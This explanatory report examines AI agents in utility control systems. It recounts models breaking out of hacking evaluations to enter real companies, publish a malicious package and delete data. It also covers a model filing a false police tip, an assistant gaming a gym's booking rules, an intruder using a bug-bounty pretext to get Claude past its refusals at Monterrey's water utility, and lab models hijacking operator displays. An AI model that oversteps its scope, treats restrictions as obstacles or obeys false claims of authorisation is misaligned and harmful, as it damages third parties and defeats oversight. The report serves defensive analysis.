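| Google cooling, 2018 | Neural networks | Acts alone | Cooling settings |
| Imperial College heaters | Language-model agents | Acts alone | Two laboratory heaters |
| Drainage pumps in eastern China | Language-model agents | Acts alone | Simulated pumps |

None of the language-model agents in the table can write to live plant equipment. The third grade is also empty, which is odd given how often companies promise human approval. Google's experience suggests this may be because staff who have to confirm every small adjustment do about as much work as before, which creates pressure to go straight from advice to automatic control. Approval makes more sense for rare, consequential commands, such as shutting down a station, than for adjustments every five minutes.

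There is therefore little public evidence of agents with write access to plant controls. This doesn't show that such agents are rare, because utilities have little reason to publicize them and doing so could help attackers.

### Why operators want agents

Operators want help mainly because they have too few people. AWS says demand for connection studies is growing faster than the supply of qualified engineers. More than 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting to connect to the US transmission grid at the end of 2025. In Texas, requests from large consumers such as data centres reached about 410 gigawatts in March 2026. Many of those projects will never be built, but engineers have to study them anyway. Vyas and Mercangöz cite an industry estimate that retirements and shortages could leave 2.1 million American manufacturing jobs unfilled by 2030, and manufacturers compete with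 infrastructure operators for some of the same technicians. The shortage is a strong argument for agents that prepare data but a weaker one for agents that control equipment, because a utility short of engineers also lacks people to supervise the agent or run the pumps by hand when it fails.

The second argument is speed. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, and PNNL says its demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. Todd Hay, a PNNL researcher, argues that people cannot work that fast and need automated tools to sort the information so they can make an informed decision.

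PNNL's argument supports more automation than PNNL proposes, because no operator can make a decision in tens of milliseconds. A response that fast has to be automatic, and a PID controller or a protective relay (a device that cuts off a faulty line by itself) suits the job better than a language model. Advice is useful for slower decisions, such as how to reroute power over the next hour. Between those two timescales, there is room for software that acts within a minute or so. In a British pilot in December 2025, software from the start-up Emerald AI cut a data centre's energy use by more than a third in under a minute when the grid was under simulated strain, according to National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026). National Grid Partners is an investor in Emerald AI. Here too, the software acted on the customer's equipment and could not operate the grid's own switches.

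The third reason is that one fault in a plant can set off hundreds of alarms, and the operator has to find the one that matters. Vyas and Mercangöz add that serious faults are so rare that few operators have practised handling them, and that people under stress tend to work from memory and skip the written procedure. An agent could help by reading every alarm and retrieving the right procedure, without needing write access. But it could leave out the alarm that matters, and an operator who has stopped reading the full list would have no way of knowing.

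These pressures have made utilities keen on AI but slow to install it. In National Grid Partners' survey of American utility innovation leaders, 78% said they were deploying at least one AI application to manage connection demand. But 84% said their organisations needed more than a year to go from a pilot to full rollout, up from 66% in 2024. Respondents blamed a lack of staff with AI skills and the industry's cautious culture. Some of that caution is probably useful for control systems.

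### What regulators have been able to learn

On 17 September 2026 New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, opened an audit of AI use at the state's gas, water and electric companies (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). The order opening the audit describes the commission's concerns but contains no findings. It gave utilities 60 days, until mid-November, to list every use of AI and submit their AI policies. Further reports are due twice a year, and the commission will use them to decide what rules it needs (WXXI News, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*).

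The concerns include false outputs, cyberattacks and "misconfiguration errors", which would cover a credential that grants too much access. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service called possible failures and misconfigurations of AI in critical infrastructure a new category of risk.

The AI uses that the utilities had already disclosed all involve reading data or giving advice, as the companies describe them. The utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity use, and the New York Power Authority analyses drone images to manage vegetation near its lines. Con Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI in customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find equipment problems early.

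The commission's definition of an AI system covers software that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", categories close to the grades of access. An inventory that listed these categories separately would show which utilities let AI systems make decisions. Including each system's credentials would make the inventory even more useful, because a program that only makes recommendations may have an account with permission to do more.

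Attorney General William Tong and the state consumer counsel petitioned Connecticut's utility regulator in October to review each AI system that utilities use and its level of human oversight. Tong said that his office knows the state's utilities use AI but that the extent is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, thought most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is mostly an inconvenience when the system forecasts demand, but after an unexplained pump stoppage, engineers would need that information to tell whether the agent had misread its task or followed an instruction that someone planted.

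## AI agents that overstepped without an attacker

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their own models had entered or altered other people's systems while working on tasks the companies had set, with no attacker involved. None of these cases involved industrial controls, so a utility cannot use them to predict what an agent would do to a pump. They do show how agents have behaved when a task stalled and the agents had more access than anyone intended.

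### Hacking tests on the real internet

AI companies test how well a new model can hack before they release it. In a common format called capture the flag, the model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which disclosed three incidents involving its Claude models. It found a fourth in August.

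Anthropic told the models that the exercise was a simulation with no internet connection, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. The instructions did not limit where a model could look for the hidden text. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products because the tests were meant to measure raw ability.

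| Model | What led it outside the test | What it did there | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the hidden text on its assigned target | Entered a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan needed an account at a public software library | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
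| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into neighbouring systems that belonged to strangers | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had cut off its own target by accident | Took control of an outsider's machine, changed settings and read one person's details | It used up its computing allowance |

Nobody had given the models credentials for any of these companies. Their excess access was an open network connection, which they used to gain further access. The early Opus 4.6, for example, found a password in a file and used it to become an administrator. Mythos 5 obtained the security firm's credentials when the firm's scanner installed the package. A utility that counts only the keys it has issued to an agent can therefore underestimate what the agent can access, because staff also leave passwords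 in manuals, scripts and shared folders.

Anthropic found the incidents by searching its records, long after the runs had finished. The first search, of 141,006 runs, missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

The software library PyPI removed the malicious package within about an hour, but the security firm had already leaked credentials, which it could replace only once it knew about the leak. The company that Opus 4.7 entered was worse off. It could perhaps restore a deleted account, but it could not make several hundred copied records private again.

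### A change of judgement at Anthropic

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had arguably been reasonable in assuming that the systems they found were part of the exercise. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, revised that view. It concluded that the models had pursued the task recklessly and shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The Next Web's later article, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, still attributes the incidents to misconfiguration and false information.

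The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5, the model that published the package. Anthropic showed each result the model had received from its tools, without the rest of the record, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly said so for about 1% during the incident.

Anthropic also replayed the incident from the moment the model chose its plan, adding realistic details such as genuine-looking security certificates. These details raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test about 45% of the time with or without them. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22% of replays.

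Opus 4.7 instead wrote that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission, because the company was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic asked it at several points whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A banner on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate at which the model interacted with the system from about 69% to 23%, and the remaining interactions were mostly harmless reading. An explicit note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

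Reminders about scope quickly became less effective. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next step, but in 40% when it had taken three steps since the message.

These figures come from edited recordings, and other AI models did much of the grading, so Anthropic trusts the comparisons more than the absolute percentages. The revision is fairly credible because it makes the company's products look worse than the July account did. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned, and that models are unlikely to behave this way when nobody has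 told them to attack something.

Giving the research model a way to give up made a large difference. When Anthropic replayed its run with a command that let it end an impossible task without penalty, the model used the command every time, within four steps of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to do the same during its actual run, but the command failed because of a configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times, some before it reached the outsider's machine and some after.

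### Google, Meta and one testing firm

Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a capture-the-flag test in May 2026. The test's fictional targets had the same names as real firms, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*. Gemini guessed the passwords in one case and found working ones in a public database in the other two. Google says the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases. Google learned of this from Irregular only in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*. The incident became public in September. Until then, Google had been one of the last large AI developers without a disclosed lapse of this kind (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

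Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. According to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, Meta maintained that its model had neither escaped from a closed test environment nor carried out a sophisticated attack. The distinction is fair, but entering through an open connection by simple means is still an intrusion, and the Claude models had used basic techniques too.

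Irregular ran the tests in the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases and says the same issue lay behind all three. The incidents therefore stem from one faulty set-up and are not three independent failures of supervision. The models' behaviour is more independent, because the three companies trained them separately and all of them treated a system they could reach as one they were allowed to use.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. In this case, the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

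### Forms, tokens and a false police tip

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) are milder but closer to everyday work. The models were using websites, some of which belonged to federal, state or local government, and nobody had asked them to hack anything. Anthropic calls the most common pattern persistence, in which a model that cannot finish a task "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026).

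Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples of models overstepping. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run the calculations there. An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before finally submitting a form, but it expected one more confirmation page and submitted the form several times.

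Two cases involved credentials. A local government's property map sent an access token to every visitor's browser so that the map could load. Mythos 5 used the token to query the map's server directly and got public data that normally costs money. While working for an Anthropic researcher, it did much the same with the token from a state agency's dashboard. Both tokens were meant only to display a page, but they also gave access to the database behind it. Human visitors could have done this for years, though few would have bothered to look.

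The most widely reported case began late on 18 July, when Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model seems to have been producing sample text, and Anthropic found no sign that it was trying to deceive anyone.

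The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. Officials have not explained why, so it is hard to tell whether the filter would catch a similar tip. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the event, stopped the automated process behind it and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". They could not have traced the tip themselves, because the form's name and contact fields were blank and nothing marked the sender as a machine.

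Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which cites Bloomberg. The department did not process them.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations and changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. On the day of the report, the Trump administration said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

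### A place on a waiting list

In August 2026, an AI assistant in ordinary use in Australia overstepped while booking gym classes for a customer. It altered records in the gym's booking system so that it could book further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user got the requested booking but had never approved the method, and the assistant could not put the other customer back on the list.

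The Australian Signals Directorate cited the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal goal in a way that defeats its purpose. It advises people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review their actions, especially where those actions may affect other users. A gym could repair the list by hand within minutes if somebody complained. But the assistant could, in practice, take an action that it had no permission to reverse, and an agent at a waterworks could easily be in the same position.

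### From web servers to pumps

No one knows how often a plant agent would overstep, and the published figures are a poor guide. Anthropic's first search found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so roughly 30% of the time. The overall rate is low mainly because most tasks have a permitted solution. In a plant, the permitted route tends to fail when something has already gone wrong, such as a dead sensor or a lost connection, so an agent would pose the most risk when operators are busiest.

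Agents may also behave better in real work than in tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Part of the gap seemed to come from what the models believed a test was measuring, since telling them the correct purpose or an incorrect one moved their results substantially in opposite directions. The hacking tests may therefore exaggerate the danger, but the study compared office and coding tasks, so it doesn't show how an agent would handle physical equipment such as a valve.

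An agent can overstep for the same reasons in any kind of system. One is a wrong belief about its surroundings. Suppose a utility tests a pump-scheduling agent on a copy of its SCADA system and somebody leaves a connection to the live one open. The agent's commands would reach real pumps, and telling it "this is a simulation" would remove its main reason for caution. The readings would not reveal the mistake, because a good copy looks real. Similar names add to the risk, as they did for Opus 4.7 and Gemini, since a utility with 12 stations may have 12 devices called Pump 1. A safer network would prevent test commands from reaching live equipment. A data diode, for instance, can carry live readings into the test system and nothing back.

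Another cause is that agents have treated restrictions as obstacles. Many plant restrictions look like faults to someone who doesn't know their purpose. An interlock, for example, is a rule in the controls that blocks an action while conditions are unsafe, such as starting a pump against a closed valve. An operator who sees the start command fail will probably check the valve, but an agent told to fill the tank by morning might look for another way to send the command. It could find one, because many plant protocols don't check who is sending. OpenAI now tests its models for this tendency, including whether they bypass explicit denials, according to its *How we measure alignment*.

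A written instruction to respect interlocks would help, but the fading reminders suggest it could lose force over a night of several hundred steps. Limits that the agent's credential enforces stay the same however long the agent runs. The replays also support giving the agent a reliable way to hand the job back to the control room, which takes little work and would have suited the early Opus 4.6 well.

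The third common thread is late detection. Some faults show up sooner in a plant than on a website. Operators would notice a stopped pump within hours because the tank level would fall, whereas the false tip sat in a spam folder for more than two months. But other changes in a plant have no visible effect for a long time. An agent might raise the threshold of an alarm that keeps interrupting its work, and nobody would notice until the alarm failed to sound when it was needed.

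Reading the agent's own explanations may not reveal such a change. Anthropic found that monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted its conclusion that the environment was simulated. Its newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Plant staff can also check directly by regularly comparing the settings in each controller with an approved copy that the agent has no permission to edit.

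## The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility

In January 2026 an intruder got into the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey, in northern Mexico, and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Unlike the testers in the incidents above, the intruder meant to break in. Claude identified a server that linked the office network to the plant's systems and tried to log in to it. The attempts failed, and investigators found no breach of the control network.

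The public account comes mainly from two security companies. The Israeli start-up Gambit Security found the intruder's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to examine those related to the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 artifacts, most of them attack scripts written by AI models.

### The wider campaign

Gambit's researchers found the case while searching online for traces of recent attacks. The publicly available material they found included long conversations between the intruder and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The material documented a campaign that ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. The intruder stole 195 million taxpayer records from Mexico's federal tax authority alone.

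Published victim counts differ. Gambit Security (2026) first listed ten government bodies and one financial institution, but its April technical report lists nine government organisations, including the Monterrey utility. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* lists 11 government organisations plus the utility. Among the alleged victims, the national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco said the attack had affected only federal networks. The utility did not immediately comment. Dragos worked from material that Gambit had recovered, so its report that the utility was a victim is not fully independent.

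Nobody has identified the intruder. Gambit described one person directing AI, though Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks. The only behavioural clue is the intruder's consistent use of Spanish.

### How the intruder divided the work

Claude generated about 75% of the commands that the campaign ran on remote machines. The intruder ran it in Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and execute commands on a computer. Over 34 sessions, 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security vendor's summary of Gambit's full report. A person still chose the victims and directed the work, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the intruder broke into several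 organisations manually.

A custom program collected technical data from breached servers and passed it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which turned it into structured reports in Spanish. At the tax authority, this produced 2,597 reports on 305 servers. The intruder then gave the findings to Claude, which used them in the next round of the attack. Sorting through the contents of hundreds of unfamiliar machines normally slows intruders down, and GPT-4.1 removed much of that delay.

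Claude also wrote the main toolkit for use inside a breached network, about 17,000 lines of code that relied on publicly documented techniques. When a part failed, Claude rewrote it and tried again. Dragos estimates that this cut development from days or weeks to hours.

The model's safeguards slowed the intruder but did not stop the campaign. The intruder claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Claude objected when the instructions included erasing records of the work. "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags," it replied. The intruder then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, and Claude complied. At the tax authority, about 40 minutes passed between the first refusal and the first commands running on a live server. Claude still refused some requests later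 in the campaign.

In the Anthropic tests, Opus 4.7 had wrongly assumed that it had permission to enter a real company, whereas at Monterrey the intruder supplied the false permission. The model could not check the claim from inside the conversation in either case, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's judgement to decide who is authorised.

### The server between the two networks

The intruder probably entered the utility's office network through a vulnerable web server or with stolen credentials, according to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Used Claude AI to Attack on Water and Drainage Utility Systems*. The intruder then asked Claude to survey the network broadly, without mentioning plant controls. Claude found a machine hosting an industrial gateway, software that collects data from plant equipment and presents it to office systems. Claude recognised the gateway, rated it a high-value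 target because of its connection to critical infrastructure, and recommended trying it first. Dragos says this happened within hours of Claude gaining access to the office network.

A gateway of this kind is a product of convergence. It translates readings from plant protocols, which office software generally can't read, and shows them on a web page inside the office network. Dragos describes the Monterrey platform as providing both monitoring and control, so it may also have been able to send commands to the plant.

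The gateway's login is unusually important because the firewall between the two networks can't stop an intruder on an office computer from reaching it. For the gateway to work, the firewall has to let office computers connect to the gateway and let the gateway connect to the plant. At Monterrey, the login was a single password, so a thief who had it could log in just as a maintenance planner would.

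If a copy of the historian sat in an intermediate zone, as NCSC recommends, office staff would not need to reach the gateway. With a data diode, an intruder with the correct password would get only tank levels. It is unclear how much of Monterrey's plant an intruder could have controlled from the gateway.

Claude read the vendor's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and directed two rounds of automated login attempts. Some of the passwords came from the intruder's earlier thefts at other government bodies. Every attempt failed, and the intruder moved on to stealing data from other systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. The intruder stole about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of vendors' bids from the utility.

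SOCRadar attributes the limited damage to ordinary good practice. The utility had kept its systems patched and maintained and had been careful with credentials, which also hindered attempts to spread through the office network. At the tax authority, the same intruder obtained credentials for the whole network. The comparison is rough because the intruder may have tried harder where the data was more valuable. Still, it suggests that basic defences made a large difference against an attacker with these tools.

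The finding that nobody reached the controls is fairly strong. Dragos's artifacts came from the intruder's side, so they should show in some detail what Claude attempted, though they might not include something the intruder did by hand. Still, the campaign was mostly about identity records, and a person looking for those had little reason to return to a water plant.

### What Dragos concludes

Dragos mainly concludes that AI sped up known techniques and made plant systems easier to notice. Dragos found no new ability to attack industrial equipment. It also notes that far more intruders work in office networks than in plant networks, and many of them would overlook a gateway without knowing what it was. An AI model that explains the gateway leads some of them towards the plant.

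AI could lead to more successful attacks by pointing out gateways to intruders, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 intruders enter water utilities' office networks in a year, two of them would recognise a gateway, and one attempt in 50 succeeds. The expected number of successes is 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. If AI points out the gateway to all 100, the expected number rises to two a year.

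WaterISAC, the American water sector's body for sharing threat information, largely agrees in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). It says that AI is making plants easier to target without introducing new methods "(yet)", and that utilities have less time between a breach of the office network and an attempt on the plant.

Dragos also warned against hype when it published its findings in May 2026, saying that its investigations had not shown attackers using autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure. This fits Monterrey, where a person began the intrusion and gave Claude its tasks. But Claude suggested the most consequential step, moving towards the plant, although nobody had asked it to look for one. A utility therefore cannot assume that an intruder who came for billing data will not also target its pumps.

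Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge". The case does not support a claim that strong, because the attempt ended at a login page and nobody learned what Claude could have done beyond it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) distinguishes between sending a command to a controller, which is easy, and knowing which command will wreck the machine, which takes engineering knowledge. The article says the gap between the two starts to close at Monterrey. But Claude showed there only that it could recognise a piece of software and read its manual, which is far less than knowing how a particular pump fails.

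Later evidence suggests that the models can help attackers further. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports tests in which Claude helped to develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use. State-backed groups, which have attacked water and power systems for years, can also hire engineers who already know these systems.

Monterrey may not remain the only such case in the region. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a separately tracked campaign that was active in April and June 2026 and affected a transport organisation, government ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. Its operators also appear to have used commercial language models to fix scripts that failed. They left their chat interface exposed on the internet, much as the Monterrey intruder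 left conversations with Claude where researchers could find them. Researchers know about both campaigns partly because the intruders were careless, so more careful intruders may be doing the same thing undetected.

Both companies behind the Monterrey findings have something to sell. Gambit, whose product helps companies recover from attacks, released its research on the same day that it announced $61 million in funding. Dragos sells monitoring and threat detection for plant networks (Dragos' *Your Partner in OT Cybersecurity* is its sales page), and its main advice is that utilities need these in addition to firewalls, patches and good passwords. Prevention worked at Monterrey, but the advice is still reasonable, since a burst of failed logins at a gateway is easy to spot and would have warned staff that someone was already inside the office network. Dragos' warning against hype makes its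 account more believable, because a more frightening one would probably have sold more monitoring.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

Anthropic told Bloomberg in February that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It said the intruder had kept probing Claude until the safeguards gave way, and that the model had still refused some demands during the campaign. The company feeds examples of misuse back into Claude. It also said Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included probes that can disrupt misuse. Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic about the Dragos findings in May, but its article, *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, included no reply.

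OpenAI's description of the incident changed somewhat. In February it said that it had identified the intruder's attempts to break its usage rules and that its tools had refused to comply. In May it told Infosecurity Magazine that the attack had used "non-OpenAI models", but acknowledged that the intruder had used GPT-4.1 in parallel to analyse and summarise material from the breached systems. It called such analysis "inherently dual use", because security teams do the same when investigating an attack. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the first covered only the requests that OpenAI's models refused. OpenAI also banned the accounts involved.

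The dual-use point is fair, and dual use makes misuse harder for an AI company to detect. A request to summarise a server's settings looks much the same whether it comes from the server's owner or from a thief. Bans also come after the misuse, so a utility has to plan for an intruder whose AI tools are working.

### If the utility had its own agent

Nobody has reported that the Monterrey utility ran an AI agent. The intruder was already in the office network and knew which server to try, but lacked a login. If the utility had used an agent to plan pumping and given it an account on the gateway, the agent's credential would have supplied that login.

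Such a credential may also be easier to find than an employee's password. An agent that runs unattended has nobody to type in a password, so its key or token must be stored where the software can read it, often in a file on a server. According to SOCRadar, the data that the intruder's GPT-4.1 program took from servers included credentials and SSH keys, which are files that let one machine log in to another.

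| | Guessing the gateway's password | Using the agent's stored key |
|---|---|---|
| What the intruder needs | A correct guess | Access to the machine that holds the key |
| What the records show | Many failed logins | An ordinary login by the agent |
| What limits the harm | The strength of the password | The scope of the key |

Once an attacker has a stolen key, only the limits on what that key can do protect the pumps, because the attacker can log in without guessing the gateway's password or triggering an alarm that counts failed logins.

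The intruder might not need to find the key, because someone inside the office network can often edit the documents an agent reads and so attempt prompt injection. Changing the key would not help in that case, because the agent would use the new one.

At Monterrey, Claude tried passwords that the intruder had stolen from other government bodies, and none of them worked. But if a vendor ran pump-planning agents for several towns with the same key, an intruder who stole it from the least protected town could open the gateways of all the others.

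## Laboratory tests of AI models on industrial controls

Claude never got past a login page at Monterrey, so that case does not show what a model could do with access to plant controls. Several groups tested this in laboratories during 2026, on equipment they owned or simulated. Each test covers only part of an attack that would run from an outside connection to damage in a working plant.

### Booz Allen's test factory

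The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published its test on 6 October 2026. Its isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, is set up like a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of office and plant devices arranged in layered zones. The devices include real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The operators told the models which parts of the network to work in but gave them no code or engineering documents, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. The firm used two advanced models from leading AI companies and did not name them, according to the Greek technology news site Infocom.

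The models met all eight objectives that Booz Allen set. In one run, a model went from breaching the factory's outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model took minutes to find the robotic arm, gain administrative control of it, map its protected zones and limits of movement, and move it. The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer might. The main change was speed, since one run combined work that used to require several specialists and take days.

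The models had to stop for human approval before they exploited a flaw or caused any physical effect, so the arm moved only after a person agreed. The approvers expected these requests and knew that nobody depended on the equipment. A lone operator on a night shift would find such requests much harder to judge, especially if several arrived within 16 minutes.

An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, notes that Booz Allen chose both the environment and the objectives, and that independent replication is still needed. The models' perfect score is also less informative about the limits of their ability than failures on two harder objectives would have been.

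Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of plant systems. The firm released an earlier report on AI attackers together with a product that lures attacking AI towards decoys, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. The firm acknowledges that the factory results are preliminary and that the consequences in a real plant would depend on its design, mechanical safeguards and the attacker's access.

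### A gateway with 14 open sessions

The most useful finding for other plants is that the laboratory's SCADA gateway was already logged in to 14 devices. The gateway connects the SCADA software to plant devices, and it held live sessions with devices in both of the factory's process cells, including every PLC the model had identified. An intruder who controlled the gateway could therefore reach all 14 devices without another password.

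These sessions are a form of standing access held by a machine rather than a person or an agent. They stay open because software that requests readings every few seconds would waste time logging in for each one. But an open session may also carry commands. The controller cannot distinguish commands sent by an operator using the gateway from those sent by an intruder who has taken it over, so a strong password on the controller no longer helps. At Monterrey, the gateway's login kept the intruder out, and the Booz Allen test gives an idea of how much can depend on one such login.

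The gateway also gave the model a route to the operators' displays. The model wrote that it could send real commands to the controllers while making "the operator screens lie". This was an inference, and no operator was deceived. The model first edited a version of the display that nobody was using, worked out why nothing had changed, and then took over the whole screen in the control room. An operator would notice a hijacked screen at once, but a false reading of 75% on a draining tank could go unnoticed for hours. Eurasia Review recommends that manufacturers keep independent measurements of production. A water utility could similarly use a tank gauge that sends its readings to staff without going through the gateway.

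A gateway that holds open write sessions to all 12 of the utility's pumping stations gives the same access as a single key to all of them. Narrowing the scheduling agent's own credential would achieve little if the agent could also run commands on the gateway. The utility would also have to narrow the gateway's sessions, for example by making most of them read-only or by giving each group of stations its own gateway.

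### Which defences slowed the models

Firewalls, network separation and endpoint protection (software that monitors individual computers for malicious activity) slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop. In one run, a local setting blocked a remote command to start a motor.

A local-control setting usually makes a motor obey only the controls beside it, often so that nobody can start it from elsewhere while a technician is working on it. How well this protects against an AI model depends on how the plant implements it. A physical switch needs a person on site to turn it, but software with enough access might be able to change a setting stored in the motor drive. The plant's own operators also can no longer start the motor remotely, so the setting suits machines that staff rarely need to start from a distance.

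The models often responded to a barrier by changing methods or finding another route, so most defences only delayed them. The delay helps only if someone is monitoring the network, and the models became harder to detect as they went deeper because they used the plant's own protocols and connections that its devices already trusted. Plant traffic is repetitive, so an unfamiliar machine stands out, but an attack through the gateway may not, because the gateway is one of the most familiar machines on the network. Infocom reports that Booz Allen therefore recommends monitoring changes to controllers and processes as well. The firm also recommends that plants keep tested backups of controller logic, settings and operator displays, and rehearse restoring them.

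### From access to a lasting physical effect

An intruder can send a command to a programmable logic controller (PLC) without harming the process it controls. The PLC checks its sensors many times a minute and corrects what it finds, so one that keeps a tank at four metres may undo the intruder's change. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents could overcome these corrections.

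The researchers, from two Chinese universities and the University of Bristol, used four commercial PLCs made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. They connected each one to simulations of a single tank, a heated process, a vessel in which both level and temperature matter, and four linked tanks. The simulation sent sensor values to the real controller, and the controller's output changed the simulated process. This let the researchers study harmful outcomes without breaking anything.

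Each agent started with network access to one controller. It received a description of the process, regular status readings and a harmful goal, such as keeping the tank more than 85% full. It did not know which protocol the controller used or which of its stored values affected the process. It had 100 actions and one hour to achieve the goal. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if their own record of the simulation showed the harmful state lasting 30 consecutive seconds.

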